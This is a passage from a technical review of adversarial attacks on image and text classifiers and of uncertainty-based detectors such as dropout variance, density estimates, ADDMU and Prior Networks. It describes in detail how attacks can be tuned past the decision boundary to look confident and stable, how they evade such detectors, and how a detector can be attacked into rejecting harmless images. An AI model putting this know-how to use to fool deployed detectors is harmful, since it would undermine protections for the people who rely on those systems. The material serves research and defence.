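LeNet-5 has an oddly high VRO on benign inputs. It is 99% accurate on an easy task, with an average PCS of 0.99, yet nearly a third of its dropout runs change a correct label. (The paper's text gives the mean VRO as 0.293 instead of 0.312.) Zhang and colleagues attribute MobileNet's similar VRO to the difficulty of ImageNet, but that can't explain LeNet-5's. How dropout was set up in each network probably matters as much as the images.

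DeepFool must have produced many near-ties and a minority of confident mistakes, a mixture that its mean PCS alone doesn't show. On LeNet-5, its PCS has a mean of 0.186 and a variance of 0.114. That variance is high, since the maximum for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean is 0.151, reached only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. On both LeNet-5 and MobileNet, the mean and variance imply that at least 5% of DeepFool's adversarial examples had a PCS above 0.7. PCS still had an AUROC of 99.4% against DeepFool on LeNet-5, presumably because benign digits score even higher.

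### Testing tools give a different result

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples from the testing tools also belong in LH, though less clearly, but their own cut-offs do not support this. Of the 12 means for the testing tools, none is below 0.3 for PCS and only four are above 0.6 for VRO. On NIN and ResNet-20, DeepHunter's mean VRO is low by the same cut-offs, and its means are closer to those of benign examples than to those of any attack.

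Means are a poor summary of these groups in any case. PCS values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a variance of 0.083, and every testing-tool group has a larger variance, from 0.093 to 0.160. The tools' adversarial examples therefore have no typical PCS. Some are near-ties, and the classifier must be quite confident about others. Zhang and colleagues' view that the difference is a sign that testing tools produce more varied data than attacks is better supported.

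### Why attacks end near a tie

Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way an attack gradually lowers the probability of the correct class and stops when the label changes. At that point the correct class might have a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, for a PCS of 0.02. A testing tool instead makes random mutations, one of which might take the correct class from 0.99 to 0.10, well past the boundary, and the tool's search does not move the image back. DeepHunter's mutations include shifting and rotating the image, which can change many pixels at once.

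A short calculation shows how strongly step size limits PCS. Let $g$ be the gap between the two largest logits. From the softmax formula,

$$\mathrm{PCS} = (F_a + F_b)\tanh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right) \leq \tanh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

Suppose each step of an attack changes the difference between any two logits by at most δ, and the attack stops at the first wrong label. The correct class is still ahead just before the last step, so the wrong class can lead it by at most δ afterwards, and the PCS is at most $\tanh(\delta/2)$. For a δ of 0.1, this bound is 0.05. If there are only two classes in Zhang and colleagues' example of a mutation, one move changes the logit difference by 6.8 and the PCS ends at 0.8.

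The explanation seems to fail for half of the attacks, though, because FGSM and BIM as published do not stop when the label changes.

The explanation is that Zhang and colleagues ran all four attacks at the default settings of Foolbox, a Python library whose attacks tune their own settings to find the smallest change that fools a model. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) explain in *Foolbox* that they built the library around this smallest change because it is the most comparable measure of robustness. They state that the library's version of FGSM searches for the smallest step that makes the input adversarial, so the user need not choose a step size.

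Zhang and colleagues do not name the version they used, but the library's documentation, Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, spells out defaults that fit this account:

| Attack | Default behaviour in Foolbox |
|---|---|
| FGSM | Tries up to 1,000 step sizes between 0 and 1, in increasing order, until the label changes |
| BIM | Runs a binary search of 20 steps over ε and the step size, and ends each run at the first wrong label |
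| Carlini–Wagner | Uses a confidence setting κ of 0 |
| DeepFool | Takes up to 100 steps, with no search afterwards for a smaller change |

For BIM, the listed ε of 0.3 is only a starting value for the search. The documentation for a later Foolbox release describes the same behaviour for FGSM.

With these defaults, FGSM and BIM act as minimum-distance attacks, although the rest of the literature treats them as fixed-budget attacks. The agreement among the four attacks therefore shows only that four ways of approaching the boundary all end near it. It provides little evidence about how FGSM or BIM behave with a fixed budget.

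The default settings also predict some of the differences between attacks. BIM's 20-step binary search can locate the boundary far more finely than FGSM's grid, whose sizes are 0.001 apart. BIM should therefore end with a lower PCS than FGSM, and it does on NIN, ResNet-20 and MobileNet, by a factor of at least 11. It does not on LeNet-5, but both values there are below 0.02.

DeepFool left LeNet-5 and MobileNet more confident than FGSM did, an odd result that may have a similar cause. DeepFool jumps to where it estimates the boundary to be, and if the estimate is poor, the last jump can land well beyond the actual boundary. BIM's binary search would correct such an overshoot, but DeepFool has no comparable step. This explanation is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues do not examine it.

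Stopping near a tie does not fully explain the high VRO. If dropout disturbed two tied classes evenly, about half the runs would keep the wrong label and VRO would be near 0.5. The means for BIM, Carlini–Wagner and FGSM range from 0.65 to 0.87, so most dropout runs gave a different label. This may be because an attack fits its changes to the complete network, and switching off units undoes part of their effect. The comparison of groups did not include clean images with an equally small PCS, which would make a good control. If their VRO were just as high, VRO would reflect closeness to the boundary, not anything specific to attacks.

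### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The 2020 figures are dated. They describe convolutional networks introduced between the 1990s and 2017, under the default settings of one library. Zhang and colleagues argue that their method applies to any classifier for which the uncertainty measures can be computed, but they tested it only on convolutional networks. Recent measurements are mixed, and none of those below repeats the original comparison of PCS and VRO.

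In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) appear to have found the same pattern. They trained a ResNet-50, another convolutional network, to recognise landmines and other munitions, and ran it 100 times per image with dropout on. For one image of a grenade, the variance across runs was 0.222 before any attack. It rose to 0.555 under their strongest FGSM attack and to 5.614 under their strongest PGD attack.

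This is weak support, partly because the figures come from a single image. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so 5.614 can't be the variance of a probability and is presumably that of a logit. Lekhak and colleagues placed dropout just before the last layer. With that design, doubling every activation that feeds the last layer roughly doubles the gaps between the logits and quadruples their variance, so the softmax output would become more confident while the variance rose. Lekhak and colleagues also caution that variance might not follow the same trend under other attacks.

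Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, again with older convolutional networks. They disturbed the image rather than the network, sliding a dark square across the image and averaging the entropy of the prediction over all positions. A high average means the classifier becomes unsure when part of the image is hidden.

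Adversarial examples generally scored higher than clean images, in line with the common pattern. But for four of the nine attacks (BIM, PGD and two related methods), the scores were distributed much like those of clean images. In the 2020 study, PCS detected BIM more easily than that study's other three attacks on every network except LeNet-5. The two studies use different measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. A likely reason for the difference is that the attacks stopped at different points, since BIM can continue well past the boundary when it does not search for the smallest change.

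Systems that generate text have shown a smaller drop in confidence. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked models that take in sound, images and text by altering only the sound. It defines confidence as the exponential of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On a set of questions about audio and video, an attack that succeeded 96% of the time lowered average confidence only from 0.930 to 0.850. On a second dataset, AVSD, two of the four attack objectives compared raised average confidence by 0.01, and the other two lowered it by 0.01. Averages don't show how much the scores for clean and attacked inputs overlap, but differences this small would give a detector little help in telling them apart.

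The clearest departure from the pattern comes from CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of CLIP built on a transformer, a newer design than the convolutional networks of 2020, on 16 datasets. They used PGD, AutoAttack (which combines several strong attacks) and a version of Carlini–Wagner, each with 100 steps and an L-infinity limit of 1/255. On most datasets, the entropy of CLIP's predictions fell under all three attacks, meaning its predictions were usually more confident after an attack than before.

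Lu and colleagues used both a newer architecture and fixed-budget attacks, so their result does not show that transformers respond to attacks differently. The limit of $\tanh(\delta/2)$ applies to any classifier with a softmax output. An attack that approached CLIP's decision boundary in small steps and stopped at the first wrong label would therefore also produce a low PCS. It would not necessarily produce a high VRO, which depends on how dropout disturbs the particular network.

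## Adversarial examples that look confident

An attack that keeps altering an input after the label changes can make a classifier more confident about that input than about an ordinary one. Detectors that flag uncertain inputs then do worse than guessing. Researchers have found such adversarial examples for photographs, handwritten digits and short texts, although a few of the most cited figures came from faulty code or mean less than their descriptions suggest.

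### Cats and dogs under a fixed budget

Smith and Gal tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and ran it 20 times per image. They attacked it with FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. Each attack had an L-infinity budget of 5 or 10, presumably on the 0–255 pixel scale. The detector had to tell attacked images from a mix of clean images and images with random noise.

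The table gives the AUROC of two dropout measures at a budget of 5, in per cent, and how often each attack changed the label:

| Attack | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 7 | 73 | 90 |
| MIM | 5 | 66 | 92 |
| FGSM | 43 | 56 | 56 |

An AUROC of 7% means that in 93% of pairs the network had lower entropy on the BIM image than on the ordinary one. Yet in 73% of pairs the BIM image had the higher mutual information. Both can hold because predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and the average entropy of the single runs. An attack can make the runs disagree a little more while making each of them much surer, as in this invented example with two runs per image:

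| Image | Outputs of the two runs | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single runs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ambiguous | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Adversarial | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.85, 0.15) | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.039 |

Smith and Gal suggest that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network, which would give them high entropy and low mutual information. They also noticed that averaging over dropout runs made the network less accurate than running it once, perhaps because the dropout rate was high. A high rate would raise the entropy of clean images too.

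An AUROC of 7% means the detector ranks most inputs backwards, so flagging low entropy instead of high would give 93%, well above the score for mutual information. But this reversed rule would give only 57% against FGSM, and it would fail badly against attacks that stop at the decision boundary, like those in the study by Zhang and colleagues. To use entropy, a defender would have to know in advance how far past the boundary the attacker goes.

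Neither measure was good at detecting examples made with FGSM, the weaker attack. Smith and Gal suspected that this was partly due to FGSM's low success rate. However, when they excluded the failed attacks, the AUROC of mutual information fell from 56% to 50%, so the failures had not been obscuring a clear signal.

A more serious problem is that Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three errors in the code behind these results. Statistics of the test batch leaked into the predictions, the code cropped the noisy images wrongly, and it applied softmax twice when computing the attack. After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, no evidence of successful detection remained, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. The 73% should therefore not count as evidence that mutual information detects adversarial examples. The 7% came from the same code, so it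 can't establish by itself that entropy reverses. The errors don't affect the arithmetic of how the two measures can diverge, and other experiments do show a reversal.

### Confidence grows with the budget

Feng and colleagues ran their own tests with 40 steps of PGD, at L-infinity budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They designed the attack only to change the predicted label, not to affect uncertainty. On a test set of half clean and half attacked inputs, they rejected the inputs with the highest predictive entropy first, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged it over rejection rates from 0 to 99%.

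Rejecting at random gives about 50%. Feng and colleagues put the best and worst possible scores at 87.5% and 12.5%, but they treated accuracy as rising or falling in a straight line. The exact limits are about 85% and 15% if every clean label is right and every attacked label is wrong. (FGSM leaves some labels right, so scores against it can go slightly higher.)

| Method and dataset | FGSM | PGD |
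|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, MNIST | 83 | 25 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, Fashion-MNIST | 75 | 32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77 | 23 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MNIST | 87 | 63 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Fashion-MNIST | 76 | 48 |

Dropout networks were mostly uncertain about FGSM images and rejected them early, but under PGD they rejected clean images before adversarial ones. Adding a second stage of 40 steps that directly lowered the uncertainty reduced the CIFAR-10 score only from 23% to 20%, so an attacker who didn't know about the detector would already get most of the benefit.

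Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weights from the posterior much more faithfully than dropout does, but it is too slow for large networks; the network tested here had about 100,000 parameters. HMC scored 63% on MNIST, which is better than random rejection, and did about as well as guessing on Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing, which is too harsh a description of HMC's MNIST result.

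The budget matters because PGD always has something to gain by continuing. Lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.4 to 0.001 does not change a label that is already wrong, but it raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.9 to 6.9. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured the effect on 14 CIFAR-10 models, each trained three times. They compared the probability of the top class with other signals, and the table shows the AUROC for each in per cent:

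| Signal | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the top class | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Unstable prediction under mild image changes | 82.9 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Unusual internal features (Mahalanobis distance) | 72.3 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| Shift of internal features under mild image changes | 91.4 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

At an attack budget of 8/255, the models were more confident about the attacked image than about the clean one in nearly 98% of pairs. Despite this confidence, predictions on attacked images tended to shift under mild changes (a small rotation, blur, noise, JPEG compression, and adjustments to brightness and contrast). The attacks in this comparison were not designed to evade the detectors, so Kalita and Singh call the results weak evidence.

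Gal and Smith, who also ran the cats-and-dogs test, found both patterns with one attack on one network in a smaller follow-up experiment (*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, 2018). They trained an ordinary network on artificial images of three digits and attacked it with MIM. With a budget of 0.1, MIM changed 52% of labels and the predictions had an average entropy of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for images with random noise of the same size. With a budget of 0.2, it changed 97% of labels and the average entropy fell to 0.03, below the 0.08 for noise.

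Minimum-distance attacks can also produce high-confidence adversarial examples if the attacker configures them to. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) raised the κ setting of Carlini–Wagner and of EAD, a related attack that also limits the L1 distance. The paper measured confidence as the number of standard deviations by which the top logit exceeded the average logit. For one photograph, the low-confidence version scored 4.2 and the high-confidence version scored 12. The high-confidence version needed a larger change to the image, but people could not see it. Going beyond 12 distorted the image much more.

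They then tested detectors that run a second, slightly inaccurate copy of the network and flag the input if the two labels differ. This resembles VRO, which also counts label changes after disturbing the network. Detection fell below 50% once confidence passed 8. Disturbing the network more strongly caught more attacks, but at the strongest setting about 80% of benign images also set off the detector. Samavatian and colleagues got around this by switching off more weights when the prediction was more confident, and detected 86% of attacks on one network and 88% on another. So a confident adversarial example can also be stable under modest changes to the network, which gives it high PCS and low VRO, like an ordinary benign image.

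### Gaps in dropout's uncertainty

Dropout tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data. Smith and Gal showed this on a map they made by compressing MNIST digits to two numbers. Mutual information was sensible near the training data, but further out the map had regions they call "holes", where the network was very confident even though the rebuilt images were essentially nonsense, including one it classified as a 2.

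Adversarial examples are usually made by slightly changing an image that the network classifies correctly, which is not how these nonsense images were made. They still show that dropout can be badly overconfident far from the training data, and an attack that changes real images might end up in similar regions. Smith and Gal attribute this overconfidence to dropout runs staying close to a single trained network.

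Gal and Smith compared dropout with HMC on the same kind of map. The results mostly matched, but at many points dropout's mutual information was zero while HMC's was not. They then exploited these gaps in an attack that needs no gradients. The attack lays a grid over the map, measures the network's uncertainty at each point, and picks the low-uncertainty points furthest from any training image. Of the images rebuilt from the chosen points, 76% got a class probability above 0.9, compared with 60% of nonsense images made with FGSM. They generated only 15 images, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

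Ensembles of dropout networks are overconfident on fewer inputs than single networks, because separately trained networks tend to be overconfident on different inputs. An ensemble of four reduced the success rate of MIM on MNIST from 37% to 26% at a perturbation budget of 0.1, but only from 91% to 79% at 0.175.

On cats and dogs, an ensemble of five models raised the AUROC of mutual information from 63% to 77%. That figure needs some caution because the attack is FGSM in the paper's text but MIM in its table. The experiment also follows the set-up of the earlier cats-and-dogs test, and may have the same errors if it reused that test's code.

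Gal and Smith also proved that a sufficiently ideal Bayesian network has no adversarial examples at all. The proof divides the space of images in two:

- Close to a training image, the network's output changes continuously, so there is some distance within which it keeps the correct label with high probability.
- Everywhere else, the definition of an ideal network requires mutual information to be above a set level. Predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so it must be high too, and the network can't be confident in any label.

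The argument is valid, but it assumes most of what a defender would want to know. It counts only confident mistakes as adversarial, so a wrong answer given with high uncertainty does not contradict it. It also requires uncertainty to rise quickly enough in every direction away from the data, and Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove such a network exists. The network must also treat all variations that leave a real image's class unchanged as equivalent, or it will reject almost every new image. Nobody can list all these variations for photographs.

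Their evidence that real networks come close to the ideal was that an attack on HMC did hardly better than random noise. At a budget of 0.2, MIM changed 32% of labels and noise changed 23%. But they computed each gradient on a freshly drawn network, so the attack's target kept changing. Feng and colleagues instead attacked the average prediction of ten sampled networks at a time, with a budget of 0.3 on the full MNIST dataset, and HMC's accuracy fell to 0.6%. The budgets and data differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but this result makes it hard to see HMC as close to the ideal.

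### Near and far from the boundary in text

Attacks on text usually swap words or characters one at a time and stop as soon as the label changes, so they tend to finish near the decision boundary, as the image attacks in Foolbox do. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) suspected that text detectors depended on this closeness. They checked one of the best, RDE, which measures how typical a text's internal features are of its predicted class. The gap between the top two probabilities was small for the adversarial examples RDE caught and large for those it missed.

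An ordinary attack stops once the label changes, but a far-boundary attack continues until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 on one dataset). In one text about American football, replacing a single word changed the label, with a probability of 57%, and replacing one more word raised the probability to 95%. The extra changes did little harm to quality. Human raters scored how well the altered texts kept the original meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, and film reviews averaged 3.96 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones.

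Yin and colleagues mainly tested BERT, a transformer, trained to classify film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News), business reviews (Yelp) and the logical relation between two sentences (SNLI). The table gives the share of adversarial examples that three detectors caught while flagging no more than 10% of natural texts. The attack is TextFooler, which replaces words. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary version, then for the far-boundary version.

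| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the top class | 64 → 31 | 95 → 82 | 74 → 66 | 57 → 27 |
| RDE | 63 → 32 | 96 → 72 | 72 → 32 | 46 → 43 |
| ADDMU | 67 → 62 | 99 → 98 | 79 → 73 | 69 → 54 |

Older detectors get much worse on far-boundary examples at a strict false-alarm limit, which is what matters in practice, but they still do better than random guessing. Yin and colleagues wrongly conclude otherwise because they take 50% as the F1 score for guessing. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial. A detector that flagged texts at random while keeping to 10% false alarms would catch 10% of the adversarial examples, for an F1 of about 17%. RDE scored 45% on far-boundary film reviews, and its AUROC was still 81.5%, down from 86.5%.

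It is surprising that the probability of the top class helps detect far-boundary examples at all, since Yin and colleagues chose the 0.9 limit to make them about as confident as natural texts on average. A likely reason is that these attacks also stop early, though at a different threshold. Suppose eight in ten natural texts get a top probability of 0.99 and the other two get 0.70, for an average of 0.932. If every adversarial example stops at 0.932, the averages are equal, but the adversarial example is less confident than the natural text in 80% of pairs. An attacker could remove much of that difference by aiming for 0.99, though this may not be possible for every text.

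ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues built, uses two other kinds of uncertainty. Model uncertainty is the softmax variance over 10 dropout runs. Data uncertainty measures how much confidence in the label drops when parts of the text are missing. ADDMU makes $N$ copies of the text, hides random words in each, and averages the lost probability:

$$\mathrm{DU}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - p_y(x_i)\right)$$

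Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th copy and $p_y$ is the probability of the label assigned to the full text. For the three datasets other than SNLI, there were 100 copies, 25 each with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the words hidden.

The two numbers are on different scales, so ADDMU turns each into a p-value, the share of clean texts that are at least as uncertain. It then adds the logarithms of the two p-values, a standard procedure called Fisher's method, and flags texts with a low total:

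$$\log q = \log q_m + \log q_d$$

For example, p-values of 5% and 4% have a product of 0.002, while p-values of 1% and 60% have a product of 0.006. ADDMU therefore treats a text with the first pair as more suspicious, even though the second pair includes the lowest single value. Fisher's method assumes that the two measures are independent, which is doubtful here, but this does little harm because Yin and colleagues set the threshold from the false-alarm rate rather than from the theory.

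Averaged over datasets and attacks, ADDMU improved on the AUROC of earlier methods by 3.6 points for ordinary attacks and 6.0 points for far-boundary ones. Combining model and data uncertainty did not always help. On far-boundary SNLI examples, the combination caught 54%, compared with 60% for model uncertainty alone and 32% for data uncertainty alone. Hiding a word in a very short sentence can change what follows from it, so the altered copies used to measure data uncertainty may be less reliable there. Yin and colleagues also tuned ADDMU's settings on a small set of attacked texts, which gave it some help, although it does not otherwise train on attacks.

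Some of the examples that ADDMU missed had not really fooled the classifier, because the attack had changed the sentiment of the text. Yin and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of film reviews altered by BAE, another word-replacing attack. People thought the sentiment had truly changed in 60% of the examples that ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one example, the attack had changed "bright sheen" to "bad sheen", so a classifier would be right to call the review negative.

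Far-boundary attacks raise the probability from the unmodified model but are not designed to keep the dropout runs in agreement. ADDMU's good results therefore cover examples that are confident by the first measure but often uncertain by the second. They do not show how well ADDMU would detect examples designed to look confident by both.

### Confident and certain at once

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, set up an attack to do exactly that. A high-confidence, low-uncertainty example is the smallest change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that gives a wrong label and meets two constraints:

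$$\min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \leq \mathrm{uncertainty}(x)$$

The second constraint requires the classifier to be no more uncertain about the altered input than it was about that particular original, so a detector that accepts the original based on the classifier's uncertainty must also accept the altered version.

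Uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks changes so abruptly from one input to the next that its gradient is hard to follow in an attack. Grosse and colleagues therefore attacked Gaussian process classifiers, which base their predictions on how similar an input is to the training examples. The uncertainty of these classifiers usually rises smoothly as the input moves away from those examples, so it should be hard to create adversarial examples with low uncertainty.

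The attack succeeded every time, though the confidence often ended around 0.948, just short of the required 0.95. Requiring low uncertainty as well barely increased how much the images had to be altered. On the task of distinguishing a handwritten 3 from an 8, the average change per pixel was 0.029 when Grosse and colleagues required only high confidence and 0.030 when they also required low uncertainty. The difference was also small or zero on the other image tasks for which they reported both figures. Most of the altered images looked much like the originals.

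They then showed the same examples to a Bayesian neural network that the attack had never used. The network's accuracy dropped on every task. On clean images, it tended to be confident when it was right and uncertain when it was wrong, but on the transferred examples it was confident in many of its wrong answers and unsure about some of its right ones.

For comparison, Grosse and colleagues transferred Carlini–Wagner examples made on an ordinary network, and the Bayesian network's uncertainty still changed in the expected direction. They call these examples high-confidence, but they set κ to only 0.7. With two classes, a logit lead of 0.7 gives a PCS of about 0.34, which is not confident. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of model the attack used from the effect of how far past the boundary it went.

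The experiments were also small. Each task had only two classes: two pairs of digits, two pairs of clothing items, and spam versus ordinary email. The Gaussian process classifiers learned from only 750 examples each because they scale badly. Grosse and colleagues conclude that confidence and uncertainty cannot serve as a defence. Their results do show that adversarial examples can have low uncertainty scores, even with a model designed to detect inputs far from its training data, but they provide little evidence of how common such examples are for large networks with many classes.

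Stability under changes to the image may be harder to fake. Kalita and Singh added a penalty to PGD for predictions that shifted under their six mild image changes. At a budget of 4/255 and the heaviest penalty, 6% of attacks changed the label, compared with 98% without the penalty. The AUROC of their stability score fell to 9%, but this mostly reflects failed attacks, since nearly all the attacked images in that test kept their original label. Kalita and Singh tried only one way of writing the penalty, so a better-designed attack might more often change the label while keeping the prediction stable.

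## How detectors use uncertainty

Uncertainty-based detectors rely on the assumption that adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary or away from the classifier's training images. Each design computes a different score based on that assumption, so one detector may catch an adversarial example that another misses. The designs of the late 2010s score one input at a time. Two designs from 2026 use more evidence. USAD tests inputs in batches, and AEGIS feeds several measures of instability to a second classifier.

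### Density and dropout variance

Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images. Researchers call this part the data manifold. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues assumed that attacks push images off the manifold. If an adversarial example is far from the training images of its predicted class, its internal features should look unusual. If it is close to those images but also near the decision boundary, the network's predictions for it should vary across dropout runs. Feinman and colleagues acknowledged that an example close to the wrong class and far from the boundary would be very hard to detect.

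To measure how unusual the features are, they estimate the density of training images around the input $x$:

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$\phi$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, $X_t$ is the set of training images of the predicted class $t$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the total, and one at $3\sigma$ adds 0.0001.

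The other measure is softmax variance over 50 dropout runs. A logistic regression combines density and variance into one weighted score, to which the detector applies its threshold. Feinman and colleagues trained the regression on images attacked with FGSM, BIM, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA (which changes a few pixels at a time), so the weights depend on those attacks. Their description of the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm is therefore true only of the two measures.

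The detector had to tell adversarial examples from a mix of clean images and images with random noise. Its overall AUROC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

Feinman and colleagues also ran BIM in two versions, one that stopped at the first wrong label and one that continued well past the boundary. The table compares each adversarial example with its own original on CIFAR-10 and gives the AUROC of the combined detector, all in per cent:

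| Attack | Variance rises | Density falls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | 83.4 | 76.4 | 81.1 |
| BIM, continued past the boundary | 4.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| JSMA | 93.5 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.2 |

The two versions of BIM provide some of the clearest evidence that the stopping point determines the uncertainty pattern, because the attack and the network are the same. When BIM ran longer, dropout variance rose for only 4% of images, but density fell for almost all of them, so using both measures covered cases that variance alone would have missed. On MNIST, variance still rose for 61% of the images from the longer attack, but the combined detector performed worst on this attack, with an AUROC of 82.1%.

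The 95.4% needs careful interpretation because Feinman and colleagues don't make clear whether they fitted one regression to all attacks or a separate one to each. A regression fitted only to the longer version of BIM could learn to treat low variance as a sign of an adversarial example, which would improve detection of that attack but worsen detection of the others.

Dropout variance also did well without density when Carlini and Wagner re-tested it with their own attack, catching 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the method needs a network with dropout, and that many designers had replaced dropout with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

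### A second classifier for attacked images

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, attacked every training image with FGSM, then trained a second network to tell the attacked images from the originals. This network takes the image itself as input, rather than hand-picked measures. It was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

However, the detector generalized poorly to weaker attacks and to attack methods it wasn't trained on. After training on CIFAR-10 images attacked at an ε of 0.03, it caught 99.97% of new images attacked at the same ε and all those attacked at 0.1 or 0.3, but only 0.3% of those attacked at 0.01. Detectors trained on only FGSM or only JSMA did poorly on the other attack, while one trained on both did well on both.

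This blind spot has little to do with the classifier's uncertainty. An FGSM image with an ε of 0.01 is usually closer to the original than one with an ε of 0.03, so if it fools the classifier, it is probably closer to the decision boundary. The second network may therefore miss adversarial examples that a simple PCS check would catch.

Gong and colleagues also tested attacks on the detector itself. They ran FGSM against it on images that already fooled the classifier, and it still flagged all of them. They believed that the detector withstood such attacks, but a further FGSM step adds more of the kind of change that the detector had learned to recognise. When they ran the same attack on clean images, the detector flagged at least 99% of them. They did not regard this as a problem because their aim was to block adversarial images, but anyone could use the attack to get harmless images rejected.

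### Altered networks and squeezed images

Mutation-based detection works like VRO, but with permanently altered networks instead of dropout runs. The defender copies the trained network many times, changes each copy slightly (for example, by adding noise to some weights) and discards copies that have become inaccurate. The score is the share of remaining copies that disagree with the original network's label. Like VRO, the method relies on the assumption that small changes to the network move adversarial examples across the decision boundary.

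The defender can save time by running the copies one by one and stopping when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose clean images change label on 2% of copies and adversarial examples on 20%. Each changed label multiplies the odds that the input is adversarial by 10, and each unchanged label multiplies them by 0.82. Three changes in the first five copies multiply the odds by about 670. Twenty copies without a change divide them by about 58, so the detector quickly accepts an adversarial example whose label is stable.

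Feature squeezing detects adversarial examples by altering the image. It reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the picture, runs the classifier on the original and altered versions, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. A large total suggests that the image is adversarial. The assumption is that adversarial changes are fragile details, so squeezing destroys them but preserves the content of an ordinary image.

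In effect, the score also depends on PCS, because the softmax function is steepest near a tie. Suppose squeezing shifts the gap between the logits of a two-class classifier by 1. If the classes start tied, the probabilities move from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.73, 0.27), which gives a score of 0.46. If the leading class starts at 0.99, it falls only to 0.973, which gives a score of 0.03. The same logit shift produces a score about 14 times as large at the tie, so a confident adversarial example is much harder to detect unless squeezing shifts its logits much more.

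### Prior Networks

With dropout, the spread of predictions is a by-product of training, and nobody can specify in advance where it should be wide. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) uses a classifier whose training explicitly specifies when it should be uncertain. In a single run, a Prior Network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities.

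The network does this by producing one positive number $\alpha_c$ per class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. If $\alpha_0$ is their sum, the predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / \alpha_0$, and a larger $\alpha_0$ means that the distribution is more tightly concentrated around that prediction. Predictive entropy and mutual information then follow from a formula, without any sampling:

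| Output for two classes ($\alpha$) | Prediction | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (99, 1) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| (50, 50) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.005 |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.193 |

Dirichlet parameters of (50, 50) indicate high confidence that the image is ambiguous between the two classes. For an unfamiliar image, the network should instead output (1, 1), which makes every pair of class probabilities equally likely.

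During training, the network learns to match a sharp distribution around the correct class for images from its own dataset and a flat one for images from elsewhere. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the outside images can come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The detector flags an image when an uncertainty measure such as entropy exceeds a threshold.

Like Feinman and colleagues, Malinin and Gales assume that most attacks push images off the manifold of natural images. To succeed, an attacker must then change the label without raising the uncertainty. But CIFAR-100 images are natural photographs, so on this view they lie on the manifold. Training on them alone gives the network no examples from the region where adversarial examples should be, so high uncertainty there depends on how well the training generalizes. Malinin and Gales also concede that no detector of this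 kind can avoid adversarial examples that are natural images.

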